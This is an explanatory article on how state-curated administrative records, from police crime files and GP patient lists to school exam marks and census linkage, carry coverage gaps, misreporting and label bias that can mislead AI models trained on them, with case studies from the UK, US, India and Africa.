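# Risks of training AI on state-curated administrative datasets

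## What administrative data is and how it reaches AI models

Administrative data consists of records that an organisation makes to run a service or enforce a rule, and that someone later reuses for another purpose. Examples include school rolls, hospital admissions, tax returns, benefit claims and police crime reports. Statisticians have long worked with such records. Governments now also prepare them for artificial intelligence (AI), and several have built national platforms where developers can find them. Staff fill in forms as part of their jobs, and the forms are designed for that work. A model trained on these records learns what staff wrote down, which can differ from what happened in ways that are hard to detect from the dataset alone.

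In a survey, by contrast, researchers write questions for their own purpose and put them to a sample of people. The main weakness is that some of those people never answer. In a census, officials try to collect the same few facts about everyone in a country at one date, usually every five or ten years. Published statistics are the totals and rates that analysts compute from any of these sources, such as thefts per thousand households in each district. They contain no rows about individual people or events.

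Administrative data covers the people who came into contact with a service, rather than a sample, and records the facts the service needed. ADR UK, a British programme that helps researchers use public records, warns that inconsistencies and gaps are likely because different people collect the data in different ways. Some administrative datasets are registers, which are lists meant to include every member of a population, such as all residents or all firms. Denmark and Finland keep registers complete enough for their statisticians to compile the census from them.

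### From a theft to a training set

Suppose someone steals a bicycle from a street in Leeds. If the owner is insured, they will probably tell the police, because the insurer will want a crime number. An uninsured owner who expects nothing from the police may not bother, and then no record of the theft exists. This is a coverage gap, the difference between the people or events a dataset should include and those it does include. The gap arises before any official is involved, and cleaning the data later cannot close it, because cleaning only works on records that exist.

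A bicycle owner who does report a theft might add a camera that was never in the pannier. This is misreporting, which means making a false or slanted entry to gain something or avoid trouble. Officials can misreport too. The officer taking the report must decide whether the bicycle was stolen or lost, and recording it as lost is convenient if the station's commanders are held accountable for theft figures.

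Next, someone assigns the account a code from a fixed list. Suppose the bicycle was electric, and one April the people who maintain the list decide to class electric bicycles as motor vehicles. Recorded bicycle theft falls that month and recorded vehicle theft rises, even though thieves are stealing the same things as before. This is a classification break, a change in how a category is defined or coded that makes entries before and after it differ in meaning.

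The police entry may then go through record linkage, in which analysts join entries from different datasets that they believe concern the same person. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in *National Data Library* (2026), describes a programme called Better Outcomes through Linked Data, which connects data from police forces with data from the justice, health, housing and education departments. Where the files share no common identity number, analysts must match on details such as name, date of birth and address, and the matching fails more often for some people than for others. ADR UK recommends four measures of how well it went:

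- the match rate, which is the share of records for which the analysts found a partner;
- precision, the share of the links made that are correct;
- recall, the share of the possible correct links that the analysts made;
- bias, the difference in these results between groups.

Its worked example starts with a file of 100 men and 100 women, of whom 90 men and 70 women are matched. The overall match rate is 80 per cent, but men's share rises from half of the original file to 56 per cent of the linked one. Surnames are a common cause of this gap, since women change theirs more often. ADR UK adds that names which are not typically English are generally harder to match in the UK, so a linked health file can include too few people of Asian ethnicity and give a wrong picture of diabetes, which is more common among them. Some missed matches can be recovered. For example, Chinese and Romanian people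 often write their surname first, so a linker who knows this can swap the two name fields and try again.

Analysts then clean the data by deleting duplicates, filling blanks and dropping rows that look wrong. Discarding every entry without a home postcode, for example, removes victims who sleep rough, even though the rule looks sensible. Cleaning is one part of curation, which also includes selecting, coding, documenting and maintaining a dataset. A state-curated dataset is one that a public body has selected, cleaned, coded, linked or edited before releasing it. A careful body also releases the dataset's provenance, the record of where the data came from, who changed it, how and why. Without that record, a developer who finds the April drop in bicycle theft has no good way to tell whether it reflects a new coding rule or a real fall in crime.

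A coverage gap can also create patterns that do not exist in the population. ADR UK gives the example of a study of prisoners. Suppose courts imprison members of one ethnic group more readily, and people with speech, language and communication needs are also more likely to end up in prison. The two traits will then be correlated among prisoners even if they are unrelated outside, because a prisoner who lacks one is more likely to be there because of the other. A model trained only on prison files will learn this correlation as if it held for the whole population.

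### Labels and proxy labels

In the last step, a developer chooses the outcome the model should predict, called the label. A police force may want to predict where bicycle thefts will happen, but its files contain only recorded thefts. Recorded theft is then a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one of interest. If the force wants to predict who will steal, the closest outcome on file is an arrest, which is an even less direct measure of theft.

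The size of the error follows from a simple product, leaving false reports aside:

recorded rate = true rate × share of thefts that reach the file

If 10 in every 100 households in each of two districts have a bicycle stolen each year, but 60 per cent of thefts are recorded in the first district and 30 per cent in the second, the recorded rates will be 6 and 3 per hundred. A model that fits these records perfectly will predict twice as high a theft rate in the first district as in the second. This is label bias, which is systematic error in labels that differs between groups or situations. Developers usually check predictions against records they kept out of training, but this will not reveal the bias because those records contain the same error. Detecting it requires an independent measurement, such as a retest, survey, inspection or random audit by someone with no stake in the record. Here,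 researchers could ask a random sample of households in both districts whether they had a bicycle stolen.

Labels can also be missing because officials chose not to examine a case, a problem developers call selective labels. Police pursue only some reports, so no one knows whether they could have found a suspect in the rest. Tax and benefit files have the same problem, since an inspector learns whether a claim was false only by inspecting it.

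### Three kinds of model

The oldest use is the risk model. It is trained on a table with one row per case and one column per fact, and it produces a score, such as the chance that a benefit claim contains an error. Most of the risk comes from the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, because staff act on the score.

Developers train sequence models on registers by writing each person's history as an ordered list of coded events (a birth, a diagnosis, a move, a new job) and training the model to predict the next event. Foresight, a model of health records in England, uses this method. Every event serves as a label, so there is often no single label to get wrong. Missing events matter more, because an illness that no doctor recorded looks the same in the data as good health.

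Government material reaches language models mostly as text: laws, guidance, statistical releases and web pages. A model can learn from this text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, or it can look the material up when a user asks a question. In the second case, an out-of-date page can lead to a wrong answer however well the model was trained. O'Malley, in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, favours a proposal by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, to put government data into a form that AI agents can fetch.

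### National platforms in late 2026

The National Data Library that O'Malley wrote about began as a pledge in the Labour Party's election manifesto. He had spent a couple of years asking people connected with DSIT what it was supposed to be, and none had given him a clear answer. The UK government announced over £100 million for the library in June 2025, before defining it. The OECD policy database entry *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026) records a £650,000 contract that November for a federated design, in which departments keep their own data and share the means of access. By January 2026, DSIT had published guidelines on making government datasets ready for AI and started five pilot projects. One explores whether linking records of earnings, benefits and energy use would help find households that need support with their bills, and another explores whether legal data from the National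 Archives can be made usable by AI systems.

So far, the National Data Library offers the public a better catalogue. The government's open data site, data.gov.uk, dates from 2010 and took the library's name in June 2026, according to Wray's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*. Ian Murray, then digital minister, described the library to O'Malley as "the top skin for what we've already got". It combines themed collections that its staff choose with the old directory, where public bodies list their own data. According to a minister's written answer of 19 October, in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), the team had added over 80 collection pages, and the portal listed more than 46,000 other datasets, most of them open to anyone without an application.

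The National Data Library does not hold these datasets. It states on its contact page that it cannot host data, combine datasets or provide personal information. Staff choose the collections for relevance, demand and quality, with "no precise rules", according to the library's *How we curate data*. Quality includes accuracy and completeness, but the page sets out no test for either. Staff also cannot compel anyone to improve their data. The library's roadmap (2026) places mandatory publication and mandatory standards out of scope, and Murray called his approach to other departments "more carrot than stick". O'Malley thinks the lack of enforcement power is the launch's biggest missed opportunity. It also means the library can improve the description of a police dataset without any change in how officers record theft.

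Lanman and Panayotova (2026) report in *The National Data Library* that automated tests in June on 250,260 links in the library's dataset listings found possible errors in 89,217. Their team has since removed 60,818 dead links and repaired others, cutting the share of broken links from over 30 per cent to about 7 per cent. Many links had died because a council or hospital trust had merged or closed and taken its website offline, so in many cases the data was no longer available. About 80 per cent of listings come through harvesters, programs that copy entries from publishers' own sites, which limit how accurately the library can show when a dataset was created or updated. A developer who relies on these dates could easily misjudge whether a file came before or after a change in classification.

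The library's expert advisory group ended in September 2026, and the library now comes under the Government Chief Data Officer in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the page *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026). That page dates the launch to June 2025, when the funding was announced. The library falls short of being a data commons, a shared data resource whose contributors and users help set and enforce its rules. Users can suggest data and comment on planned pages, but staff make the decisions.

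Records about individuals are shared through other routes. A pilot in Hammersmith, Leeds and Liverpool, announced on the day the library was named, is meant to connect children's health, education and childcare records. *Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards, 2026) reports that these records are often held in separate systems. O'Malley expects the pilot to run on systems outside the library. The larger route will be the Health Data Research Service, which has up to £600 million in funding and will provide a single access point to health datasets. DSIT planned for the service to start delivery by December 2026 and be fully operational in December 2030.

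The American counterpart, the Genesis Mission, uses mainly scientific data. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 (published on govinfo). The order gave the Energy Secretary 120 days to identify a first set of data and models, with provenance tracking, and to plan for adding datasets from other agencies. A year later, the US Department of Energy reported 297 research projects and 20 participating federal agencies in *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission's platform combines scientific data with advanced computing, so flaws in police or benefit records affect it only to the extent that agencies contribute such records.

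The European Union plans to do more to prepare records before AI developers receive them. The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) describes data labs that will pool, curate and label data for companies and researchers and replace names with codes. *IGLO WG Digital* (Čechmanová, 2026), a note on a Brussels meeting, gives their timetable as the last quarter of 2025 onwards. The labs are to link Europe's shared data spaces with its AI factories, which are computing hubs. The Brussels Times article *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* puts the number of factories at 19. Most health data becomes available for reuse across the member states only from March 2029.

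In March 2025, the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission opened AIKosh, a repository of datasets and models from public bodies and other contributors. China's National Data Administration coordinates a programme in which ministries, local governments and companies build "high-quality datasets" for particular industries, with the stated purpose of training AI.

### The case for using government data

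The most obvious reason to use administrative data is its scale. A condition that affects one person in 50,000 will probably not appear in a survey of 10,000 people, but a register of 10 million should hold about 200 cases. According to ADR UK, very large files can also help researchers study causes by revealing connections that nobody could have identified before. Language model developers have another reason to want government material, since publicly available training data could run out between 2026 and 2032, according to an estimate cited by the European Commission.

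However, adding more records does not reduce bias. In the earlier example, one household in ten in the district loses a bicycle, and 60 per cent of thefts reach the police file. A random survey of 1,000 households would usually land within two percentage points of the true rate, if everyone answered honestly. A police file covering a million such households would fix the recorded rate to within a twentieth of a point, but that rate would be about 6 per cent, four points too low.

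One advantage of administrative records over surveys is that they can include people who would not answer a survey. A hospital admission enters the file whether or not the patient would agree to an interview or remember the date. Records also accumulate over decades, so researchers can follow a child from school into work without running a study for thirty years and losing participants along the way.

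The last argument for administrative data is that it includes people whom research samples leave out. Survey organisations mostly sample private households, so they miss prisoners, care home residents and people in hostels. Public services deal with these people daily and keep detailed records on them. But the records cover only people who have had contact with these services, so someone who sleeps rough and stays away from hostels, clinics and benefit offices is missing from both the surveys and the records.

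## Who is missing from government records

Nobody can tell from a government list alone whom it leaves out. To find out, statisticians match it, person by person, against a second list of the same population, such as a census, a survey designed to check the census, or another register. People who appear only on the second list are counted as undercoverage, meaning the government file should include them but does not. Entries that appear only in the government file are mostly overcoverage, left by people who have died, emigrated or registered twice, although some belong to residents whom the second list missed.

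*Thirty-three myths and misconceptions about population data*, by the computer scientist Christen and the survey methodologist Schnell, lists mistaken beliefs about databases that are supposed to cover everyone. One is that these databases are complete. Tourists and international students may be missing from a health database because they have no national health number, and richer patients are missing if private hospitals don't share their records. Another is that everyone in a database still belongs there, but many organisations learn of deaths and moves late or never. Some people also register twice, because they forgot their old number or want to claim twice. Other records describe people who don't exist, such as "Tony Test" of "Testville", whom someone invented to train staff and forgot to delete. Christen and Schnell found little published on the subject and drew mostly on their own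 decades of experience, so their list shows what goes wrong but not how often.

Matching can supply the frequencies, but a file's total can be nearly right even when the file omits or wrongly includes many people. Suppose a district's file wrongly omits 1,500 residents and wrongly includes 1,000 other people. Its total is only 500 too low. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review of the US count, therefore treats the net undercount separately from the gross errors behind it, such as omissions and duplicates. Errors that cancel may be acceptable to a planner who needs only a headcount, but a model trained on this district's individual rows would be trained on 1,000 records that don't belong there and would have no records for 1,500 residents.

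### England and Wales, record by record

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has combined several administrative sources into one large file, the Demographic Index, and linked it to the 2021 Census. The index was missing very few residents but had many surplus entries. According to *Linking of the 2021 Census to massive linked administrative data*, only 0.9 per cent of census records in the areas studied had no match in the index, but 29.5 per cent of index records had no match in the census.

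To estimate the population from the index, ONS keeps only people whose records show recent activity, generally within the year before the reference date. ONS (2023) tested the result against the census and the Census Coverage Survey, a separate survey that began eight weeks after census day in 1.45 per cent of postcodes. The test used half of those postcodes, where staff checked doubtful matches by hand. The activity rules removed about 77 per cent of the surplus entries, but also removed 37,400 genuine residents, 7.3 per cent of those whom ONS could find in the index. Of the entries the rules kept, 8.4 per cent were still wrong. ONS warns that these are not official statistics and that nobody should use them for decisions. It also warns that the sample does not represent the country, because the survey deliberately favours places where few people return census forms. Even so, it is fairly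 clear that curation reduced overcoverage but caused most of the undercoverage.

The rules wrongly dropped around 11 per cent of children aged one and two, who often appear in only one source. Among adults, the rate was highest at about age 43, and higher for men than for women at most ages. Working-age men were also the most likely to be in the file by mistake, with a peak of 15.7 per cent at age 35. ONS suggests that both errors occur because these people have little contact with public services. Residents who have not updated any details for a year can be dropped as emigrants, while people who emigrated without telling anyone can stay in the file. Among entries whose only sign of activity came from the NHS patient register, 43.8 per cent were wrong, compared with 6.3 per cent where it came only from payroll or tax credit records.

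An almost correct total can hide large errors. In Harrow, in north-west London, the file's count was within about 1 per cent of the census, yet the rules had wrongly excluded 11.4 per cent of residents, and 13.5 per cent of the entries were wrong. The wrongly included were most often in their twenties and the wrongly excluded in their fifties, so the errors largely cancelled out in the headcount but distorted the age profile. These numbers are small (385 people and 305). The largest shortfall of residents in institutions was in Hart, in Hampshire, because ONS had no administrative records for the address of a military base there.

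Results like these led to the decision to hold another census. In June 2025 the UK Statistics Authority (2025), which oversees ONS, advised that administrative data was not yet mature enough to replace one. Its methods panel pointed out that some personal characteristics hardly appear in administrative files, that each department controls its own definitions, and that a 2031 census would provide a check on estimates made from records in the meantime. Another concern was that departments interrupt agreed data deliveries too often, sometimes at short notice. In July the minister, Gould (2025), replied and commissioned a compulsory census of the whole population for 2031.

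### An American census built from records

A similar exercise in the United States counted more people than the census did. In *Noncitizen Coverage and Its Effects on U.S. Population Statistics*, Brown, Heggeness and Murray-Close (2023) combined 31 sources, including tax, visa and driving licence files. They gave each person a single identifier, based on a Social Security or taxpayer number where one existed and on matching personal details where it did not. They then removed duplicates and estimated who was living in the country on 1 April 2020. Their total was 341.6 million, 3.0 per cent above the census count. An earlier run, described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Real-Time 2020 Administrative Record Census Simulation* (2023), kept to the census timetable and produced a total 2.3 per cent above the count. The later run added sources that had arrived late.

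Noncitizens seem to be most of the explanation. Brown and colleagues could link 82.3 per cent of the citizens in their file to a census record, but only 40.9 per cent of noncitizens and 15.4 per cent of noncitizens whose legal status was unknown. A failed link does not prove that the census missed someone, because 54.3 million census records lacked the details needed to identify a person. The researchers therefore assumed that these records belonged to unlinked people wherever county, age group, sex and Hispanic origin matched, and counted the people who remained. They found 6.4 million noncitizens who were apparently missing from the census, including 3.6 million whose legal status was unknown. Noncitizens in the file were also more likely to live at an address that was not on the census's list (19.8 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent of citizens).

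The extra people could instead be overcoverage, meaning residents who had died or left the country but were still counted. Brown and colleagues doubt this. Unreported deaths would inflate the numbers at older ages, but their count of people over 65 is lower than the census count. They add that most undocumented immigrants have lived in the country for years and are unlikely to have left. Departures of visa holders are harder to rule out, since the border data misses some exits. This evidence doesn't settle the cause of the gap, but the result challenges the assumption that a census always covers people on the margins better than records do.

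About 64 per cent of noncitizens with unknown legal status file tax returns, partly to document their residence in case a future reform lets them apply for citizenship.

Government records also miss people. Brown and colleagues had driving licence data from only five states, and an immigrant who crossed the border unseen and never dealt with an official would not appear in the records. The Indiana Lawyer's *Simulation suggests 2020 census missed many noncitizens* reports that the simulation also gave lower counts than the census in rural areas, mainly because more people there use post office boxes and rural route addresses, which do not show where they live.

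### What linkage loses

Both studies depend on linking records, which works best for people whose records are already good. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality reports that the share of census records without a link to administrative data rose from 8.99 per cent in 2010 to 16.39 per cent in 2020. Links fail more often for children, immigrants, people of colour, people on low incomes and residents of group quarters such as prisons and care homes. Some links fail because a neighbour answered the census for a household and did not know the dates of birth. The Census Bureau uses linked records to fill gaps in the census, so white and better-off households benefit most.

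Loosening the matching rule recovers some lost links, but it also joins the records of strangers. *Big Data is not the New Oil* (Christen and Schnell, 2021), an earlier version of their catalogue, warns that such errors get harder to avoid as files grow. Two files on the same 1,000 people contain a million possible pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. With a million people there are a trillion possible pairs and only a million correct ones, so far more strangers share a name and a birthday. An error rate from a small trial is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in a national file. A false match adds another person's illness or conviction to someone's record, while a missed match leaves out part of their own history.

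### When no record counts as no problem

The effect of a missing history depends on how the analyst treats it. Suppose that 10 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women have diabetes, and an analyst links a list of residents to a register of patients to find out who has it. Suppose also that the links succeed for 90 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women, as in ADR UK's example, and fail equally often for the sick and the healthy. If the analyst excludes the unmatched people, both diabetes rates correctly come out at 10 per cent. If the analyst records them as not having diabetes, the rates become 9 per cent for men and 7 per cent for women, and a model trained on the file will learn a difference between the sexes that does not exist.

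People can be set aside here because everyone should be on the patient register, so a missing entry is clearly an error. But most people have no hospital admissions, convictions or debts, so a failed link to those records looks the same as a clean history.

In mid-2015, the lists of patients registered with general practitioners (GPs) in England contained 2.3 million more people than the estimated population, according to the House of Commons Library. By July 2026 the excess was about six million, as the care minister, Kinnock (2026), told the doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA). Many of these "ghost patients" have moved abroad without telling their practice. Others are duplicates, such as a child registered under each parent's surname. The excess is a net figure, because the lists also omit some people. The *Patients Registered at a GP Practice Data Quality Statement* includes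 among them new migrants, babies and patients whom the NHS wrongly removed for lack of contact. Ghost patients' records show no new illnesses, so treating them as healthy residents makes diseases look rarer than they are.

NHS England now uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each patient is to have left the country. It excludes anyone with clinical activity in the previous 18 months and writes to the rest before removing them from GP lists. Pye (2026) reports in *GPs facing income loss due to list cleansing call for emergency payments* that nearly 830,000 patients have been removed since November 2025. A GP objects in the Doctors' Association UK statement *Doctors and patients urged to sign open letter over ‘ghost patient’ removals* (2026) that a patient whom no doctor has seen for years may just be healthy. The BMA's *GPs in England say Government audit of patient lists puts practices*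 (2026) adds that practices have already had to restore real patients, and that the risk of wrongful removal is greatest for older people, people with learning disabilities, tenants of shared houses and those whose first language is not English. Practices earn money for each patient on their list, so the doctors have a financial interest in the dispute.

Kinnock answers that the process was over 95 per cent accurate in a pilot, because fewer than 5 per cent of the patients referred for GP review turned out to live at their recorded address. But that figure counts everyone whose residence nobody confirmed as a success. This would include a resident who never opened the letter and whom the practice could not reach. Visiting a random sample of the addresses would give a better estimate of the error rate.

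### Known gaps and hidden gaps

Officials know about some gaps. ONS knows that it has no records for the base in Hart, so it can look for another source or adjust its estimate. But other sources have gaps too. Social media posts, for example, cover only people who post. Filling in a missing person's details from similar people also works badly if the missing people differ from the people on record.

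A hidden gap goes uncorrected because nobody using the data knows about it. Christen and Schnell recall that in October 2020 England's daily figures turned out to have missed 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests, because staff had used an old spreadsheet format that held at most 65,536 rows. The file opened normally and contained no blanks. An empty box can also mislead. If the religion box on a census form is blank, the person may have no religion or may prefer not to say.

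Knowledge of who is missing from a dataset can be lost as the data passes from one group to another. The people who extract records from an office's system know which cases they left out, but Christen and Schnell note that those who later link the files may not, and the researchers who then use the linked data are even less likely to know.

### People on neither list

Matching two lists can even give an estimate of how many people are on neither. Statisticians call the method dual-system estimation, and the US Census Bureau applies it to the census and a follow-up survey. If the survey reached 80 per cent of the people in the census, it presumably reached 80 per cent of everybody, so dividing the survey's total by 0.8 gives the population:

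estimated population = people on list A × people on list B ÷ people on both

The formula for estimating a population from two overlapping lists works if being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Imagine a district of 1,000 people, 50 of whom avoid all officials. List A includes 855 of the other 950 (90 per cent), list B includes 760 (80 per cent), and 684 people are on both. The formula gives 855 × 760 ÷ 684 = 950. It leaves out the 50 people who avoid officials because they are on neither list. Linkage errors can hide this undercount. If the analysts miss 34 of the 684 matches, the estimate happens to rise to almost exactly the correct total of 1,000.

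In practice, different lists often miss the same people. Brown and colleagues point out that people who will not answer the census may not answer the follow-up survey either, and that concealed housing is hard to find both times. Their data also hint that some people are missing from both the census and the records. Hispanic adults aged 25 to 64 make up 7.8 per cent of people found in both, but 20.3 per cent of those found only in the census. The records therefore also miss people in the group that the census seems to miss most. In England, the ONS relies heavily on GP registrations to estimate moves within the country, so its population estimates are not independent of the patient lists.

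A third source can help if it has different weaknesses. American statisticians also estimate the population by adding up births and subtracting deaths, which doesn't depend on anyone answering a questionnaire. This works for people born in the United States, but for immigrants under 75 they have to use the American Community Survey. That survey reaches only people willing to respond, so it provides little independent evidence about the noncitizens on whom the census and the records disagree most.

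## How incentives distort what officials and citizens report

A government list can include a person but contain false information about them. Whether an entry is honest depends partly on who fills in the form and what they stand to gain or lose by it. Researchers look for misreporting by comparing records with independent measurements. A discrepancy doesn't prove that someone lied, because the two figures may be based on different definitions or the independent measurement may be poor.

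### Teachers who mark their own pupils

The most direct evidence comes from the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Since 2011 its government has held a yearly exam, Pratibha Parv, for the nearly seven million children in the first eight grades of its schools, of which there are about 110,000. Teachers supervise and mark the exam in their own school. Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, checked the marks by retesting the same pupils.

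The pupils sat the official exam in January 2017. In February, surveyors hired by the researchers made unannounced visits to 283 schools and gave a test that included some of the same questions. The surveyors supervised the test themselves, and the research team marked it centrally. Singh and Berg compared only the 69 multiple-choice questions with a single right answer, so differences in markers' judgement could not affect the result.

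In the retest, pupils answered 25.1 per cent of the mathematics questions and 37.9 per cent of the Hindi questions correctly. In the official data, the same pupils scored about 64 and 72 per cent on the same questions, which is 38.9 and 33.8 points higher. The official scores were inflated on all but one of the 69 questions.

Pupils who had done worst the year before gained most from the inflation. In Hindi, it was just above 40 points for the bottom tenth of pupils and under 15 for the top tenth. In mathematics, it fell from 45 points for the bottom tenth to 30 for the top tenth. The government meant the exam to identify pupils who needed remedial teaching, so the false marks hid the children it was looking for. They also created a trend of improvement, with the average school score rising from 57 to 69 out of 100 in four years and the share of schools with failing grades falling from 21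 to 3 per cent. The independent ASER survey found that, over the same period, the share of third-grade pupils in government schools who could read a second-grade text rose only from 7 to 10.2 per cent.

These marks had no formal consequences. Pupils move up automatically until Grade 9, and civil service rules determine teachers' pay and promotion regardless of exam results. Most earlier research on misreporting had looked at exams or payments where money or careers were at stake, so a developer might reasonably have assumed that a purely diagnostic test was safe to use.

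Singh and Berg suggest, without claiming to prove it, that teachers fear questions from their superiors. One teacher told them that if the school reported its real grades, "there will be someone here from the administration with a stick". Honest marking also takes work, and nobody punishes inflated marks. The teacher's superiors have little reason to object, because the local office claims credit for the good grades and passes them up to the block, the district and the state. According to a similar explanation in Ideas for India, staff at each level start to care about the total once someone adds up the marks by school, block and district.

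Only about 53 per cent of pupils were in school for the retest, while nearly all had attended the official exam. But pupils didn't know about the retest, so they couldn't have stayed away to avoid it. Those present had slightly better official marks than the rest, so the true inflation may be a little larger. A more serious concern is that pupils may have made less effort because the retest didn't count, or revised for the January exam and forgotten the material by February.

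Singh and Berg used Grade 8 to check this. That year, the government gave Grade 8 pupils several versions of the test paper and sent their answers to another school for marking. Forgetting and low effort should affect Grade 8 about as much as Grade 7, so a smaller gap in Grade 8 suggests cheating in the lower grades. In mathematics, the gap was 54 points in Grade 7 and about 31 in Grade 8. In Hindi, it fell from 36 points in Grades 6 and 7 to about 9 in Grade 8.

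The researchers also sent observers into 51 classrooms in 17 other schools during the official exam, and the observers saw copying in 50 of the classrooms. In 20 classrooms the teacher left the room for part of the exam, and teachers commonly gave hints or helped pupils rub out wrong answers. These schools were not a random sample, and no one can tell whether the gap that remained in Grade 8 came from leftover cheating or from low effort in the retest. Even so, the difference between the grades is hard to explain without a lot of cheating.

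The official marks still preserved some information about which schools were ahead. A school that ranked ten percentile points higher in the retest ranked, on average, 4.5 points higher in the official mathematics results and 5.7 points higher in Hindi. This relationship looks moderate, although Singh and Berg regard it as strong, and chance variation in the two tests would weaken it even if nobody cheated. An approximate order is useful for training a model to pick out the weakest schools, but not for training one to estimate how many children can read.

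Individual answers were much less informative. In the grades without safeguards, pupils whose official data showed a correct answer to a mathematics question were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than other pupils to answer it correctly a month later. Singh and Berg also warn that the rankings may have remained informative only because officials paid attention to grades rather than rank. If money or blame depended on rank, schools would have a reason to distort that too.

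### Tablets in Andhra Pradesh

Singh then tested a remedy in another state. The working paper *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh, 2020), which has the same title as the later article, describes an experiment with fourth-grade pupils in one district of Andhra Pradesh. Clusters of neighbouring schools were randomly assigned to test pupils on tablets (1,694 schools) or on paper (768 schools).

Both groups of schools used the same questions. The schools that tested on paper already had the safeguards that had helped in Madhya Pradesh (several versions of the test and marking elsewhere), but their own staff supervised. In the schools that used tablets, a local education official brought the tablets and took them away afterwards. Each pupil saw one question at a time, which made copying harder, and teachers could not correct pupils' answers after the test.

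Pupils who took the test on paper scored between 21 and 28 points higher than those who used tablets, depending on the subject. Some of that difference could have arisen because children were unused to tablets. Singh's team retested pupils on paper in 117 of the schools within two weeks, with outside supervisors. The official paper results were 16 to 20 points above the retest. The tablet results were 2 to 4 points below it, which is small enough to be chance.

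This retest probably understates the cheating, because schools that tested on paper had spare booklets, which teachers may have used for revision before the surveyors came. Consistent with this, pupils who had first taken the test on paper did somewhat better in the retest than those who had used tablets. The tablets arrived with an outsider, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the device from the effect of being watched. It also covered only one exam, which gave schools no time to find ways round the new system.

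Singh also tried a cheaper check that economists had developed for Italian schools. It looks for classes with very high marks, little variation between pupils, similar answers and few blanks. The method flagged 38 to 43 per cent of classes tested on paper and 2 to 5 per cent of those tested on tablets. In southern Italy, similar methods had flagged 14 per cent of classes in mathematics and 11 per cent in language. The retest supports the method, because official marks were 17 to 21 points too high in the schools it flagged and roughly right in the others. *Improving Administrative Data at Scale* (Singh, 2024), the published version of the experiment, concludes that governments could use such checks to monitor their data cheaply.

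### Schools and ministries paid by the head

Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools in 2003, and schools that report more pupils now receive more teachers and funding. This has given head teachers a financial reason to overstate enrolment. Official enrolment jumped in 2003. In the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013), the economist Justin Sandefur compared the official figures with two household surveys, neither of which showed a rise.

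The pattern extends beyond Kenya. Sandefur and Glassman (2015) compare official figures with independent household surveys across Africa in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, and summarise the main results in the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. Across 46 surveys in 21 countries, enrolment rose 3.1 percentage points more in the official data than in the surveys, making the increase look about a third larger. They found no such bias outside Africa. The gap between the two sources was only 2.4 points before countries abolished school fees and grew by roughly 10 points afterwards.

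Parents gain nothing by falsely reporting in a survey that their child is at school, so the surveys are reliable in that respect. The two Kenyan surveys give different levels of enrolment because their methods differ, but this matters little when both are flat over time. A change in what the figures mean is harder to rule out. If free schooling led families to register children who then seldom attended, the ministry's count of registered pupils and the surveys' attendance figures would diverge even if nobody lied. The per-pupil grants make exaggeration the more likely explanation for most of the gap, but it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from false reporting.

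Schools misled their governments in the enrolment case, and Sandefur and Glassman argue that governments misled foreign donors about vaccination. From 2000, GAVI, an international body that funds vaccines, offered eligible countries a payment for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. The rate was $20 a child, according to the slides for *The Political Economy of Bad Data*. GAVI relied on the countries' own administrative data to count the children.

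Sandefur and Glassman used 91 surveys from 41 African countries to isolate the effect of the payment. They compared changes in official and surveyed coverage before and after 2000, then did the same for measles vaccine, which the payment did not cover. The payment led countries to overstate coverage by 5 per cent. The measles comparison makes this more convincing than the enrolment result, because a parent's poor memory of injections, or a survey that missed remote villages, should affect both vaccines similarly.

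### Police forces with targets to meet

A police force with a target for its crime figures can gain by not recording some crimes. Concern about such targets led the police inspectorate for England and Wales (HMIC, now HMICFRS) to examine all 43 forces in 2014. Inspectors take a sample of calls and other reports from the public, decide which crimes the rules required the force to record, and check whether it did.

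HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) estimated that police forces failed to record 19 per cent of the crimes reported to them, or over 800,000 a year. The figure was 33 per cent for violence and 26 per cent for sexual offences. Forces also cancelled crimes they had already recorded. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these decisions and judged 664 to be wrong, including over 200 that concerned rapes. They found the correct crime category in 96 per cent of the records they reviewed.

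It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. The inspectors looked for dishonest manipulation but found little hard evidence. Officers made many allegations in an online survey, but none came forward with proof. Several forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. HMIC blamed the failures mainly on weak leadership and supervision and on officers who did not know the rules.

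Recording has improved since then. The rates below, which are percentages of reported crimes, come from HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*

| Inspections | All crime | Violence | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
| 2016–20 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 93.6 |
| 2021–22 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 96.2 |
| 2023–25 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 95.9 |

Taken at face value, the change in the violence column would raise recorded violence by 40 per cent even if the public reported the same number of attacks each year. A model trained on the files would learn a rise in violence that came only from the change in record-keeping.

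The last row is not fully comparable with the others. In May 2023 the Home Office changed the rules for victims who report stalking, harassment or coercive behaviour together with another crime by the same person. Forces now record only one crime in these cases, so their recording rate can rise even if officers' habits haven't changed. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* rules out comparison with earlier inspections for this reason. HMICFRS accepts that the violence figures are not directly comparable, but attributes the rise largely to better recording.

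The inspection is a fairly strong independent measurement because inspectors can listen to what the caller told the police. However, it covers only three months of each force's reports and takes place every three to five years. Inspectors also sample the kinds of incident in which they expect to find a crime. When HMICFRS looked separately at cases that forces had closed as antisocial behaviour against a person, it found that the forces had recorded only 51.9 per cent of the crimes involved. Thefts that owners never reported don't appear in police files, so inspectors can't count them.

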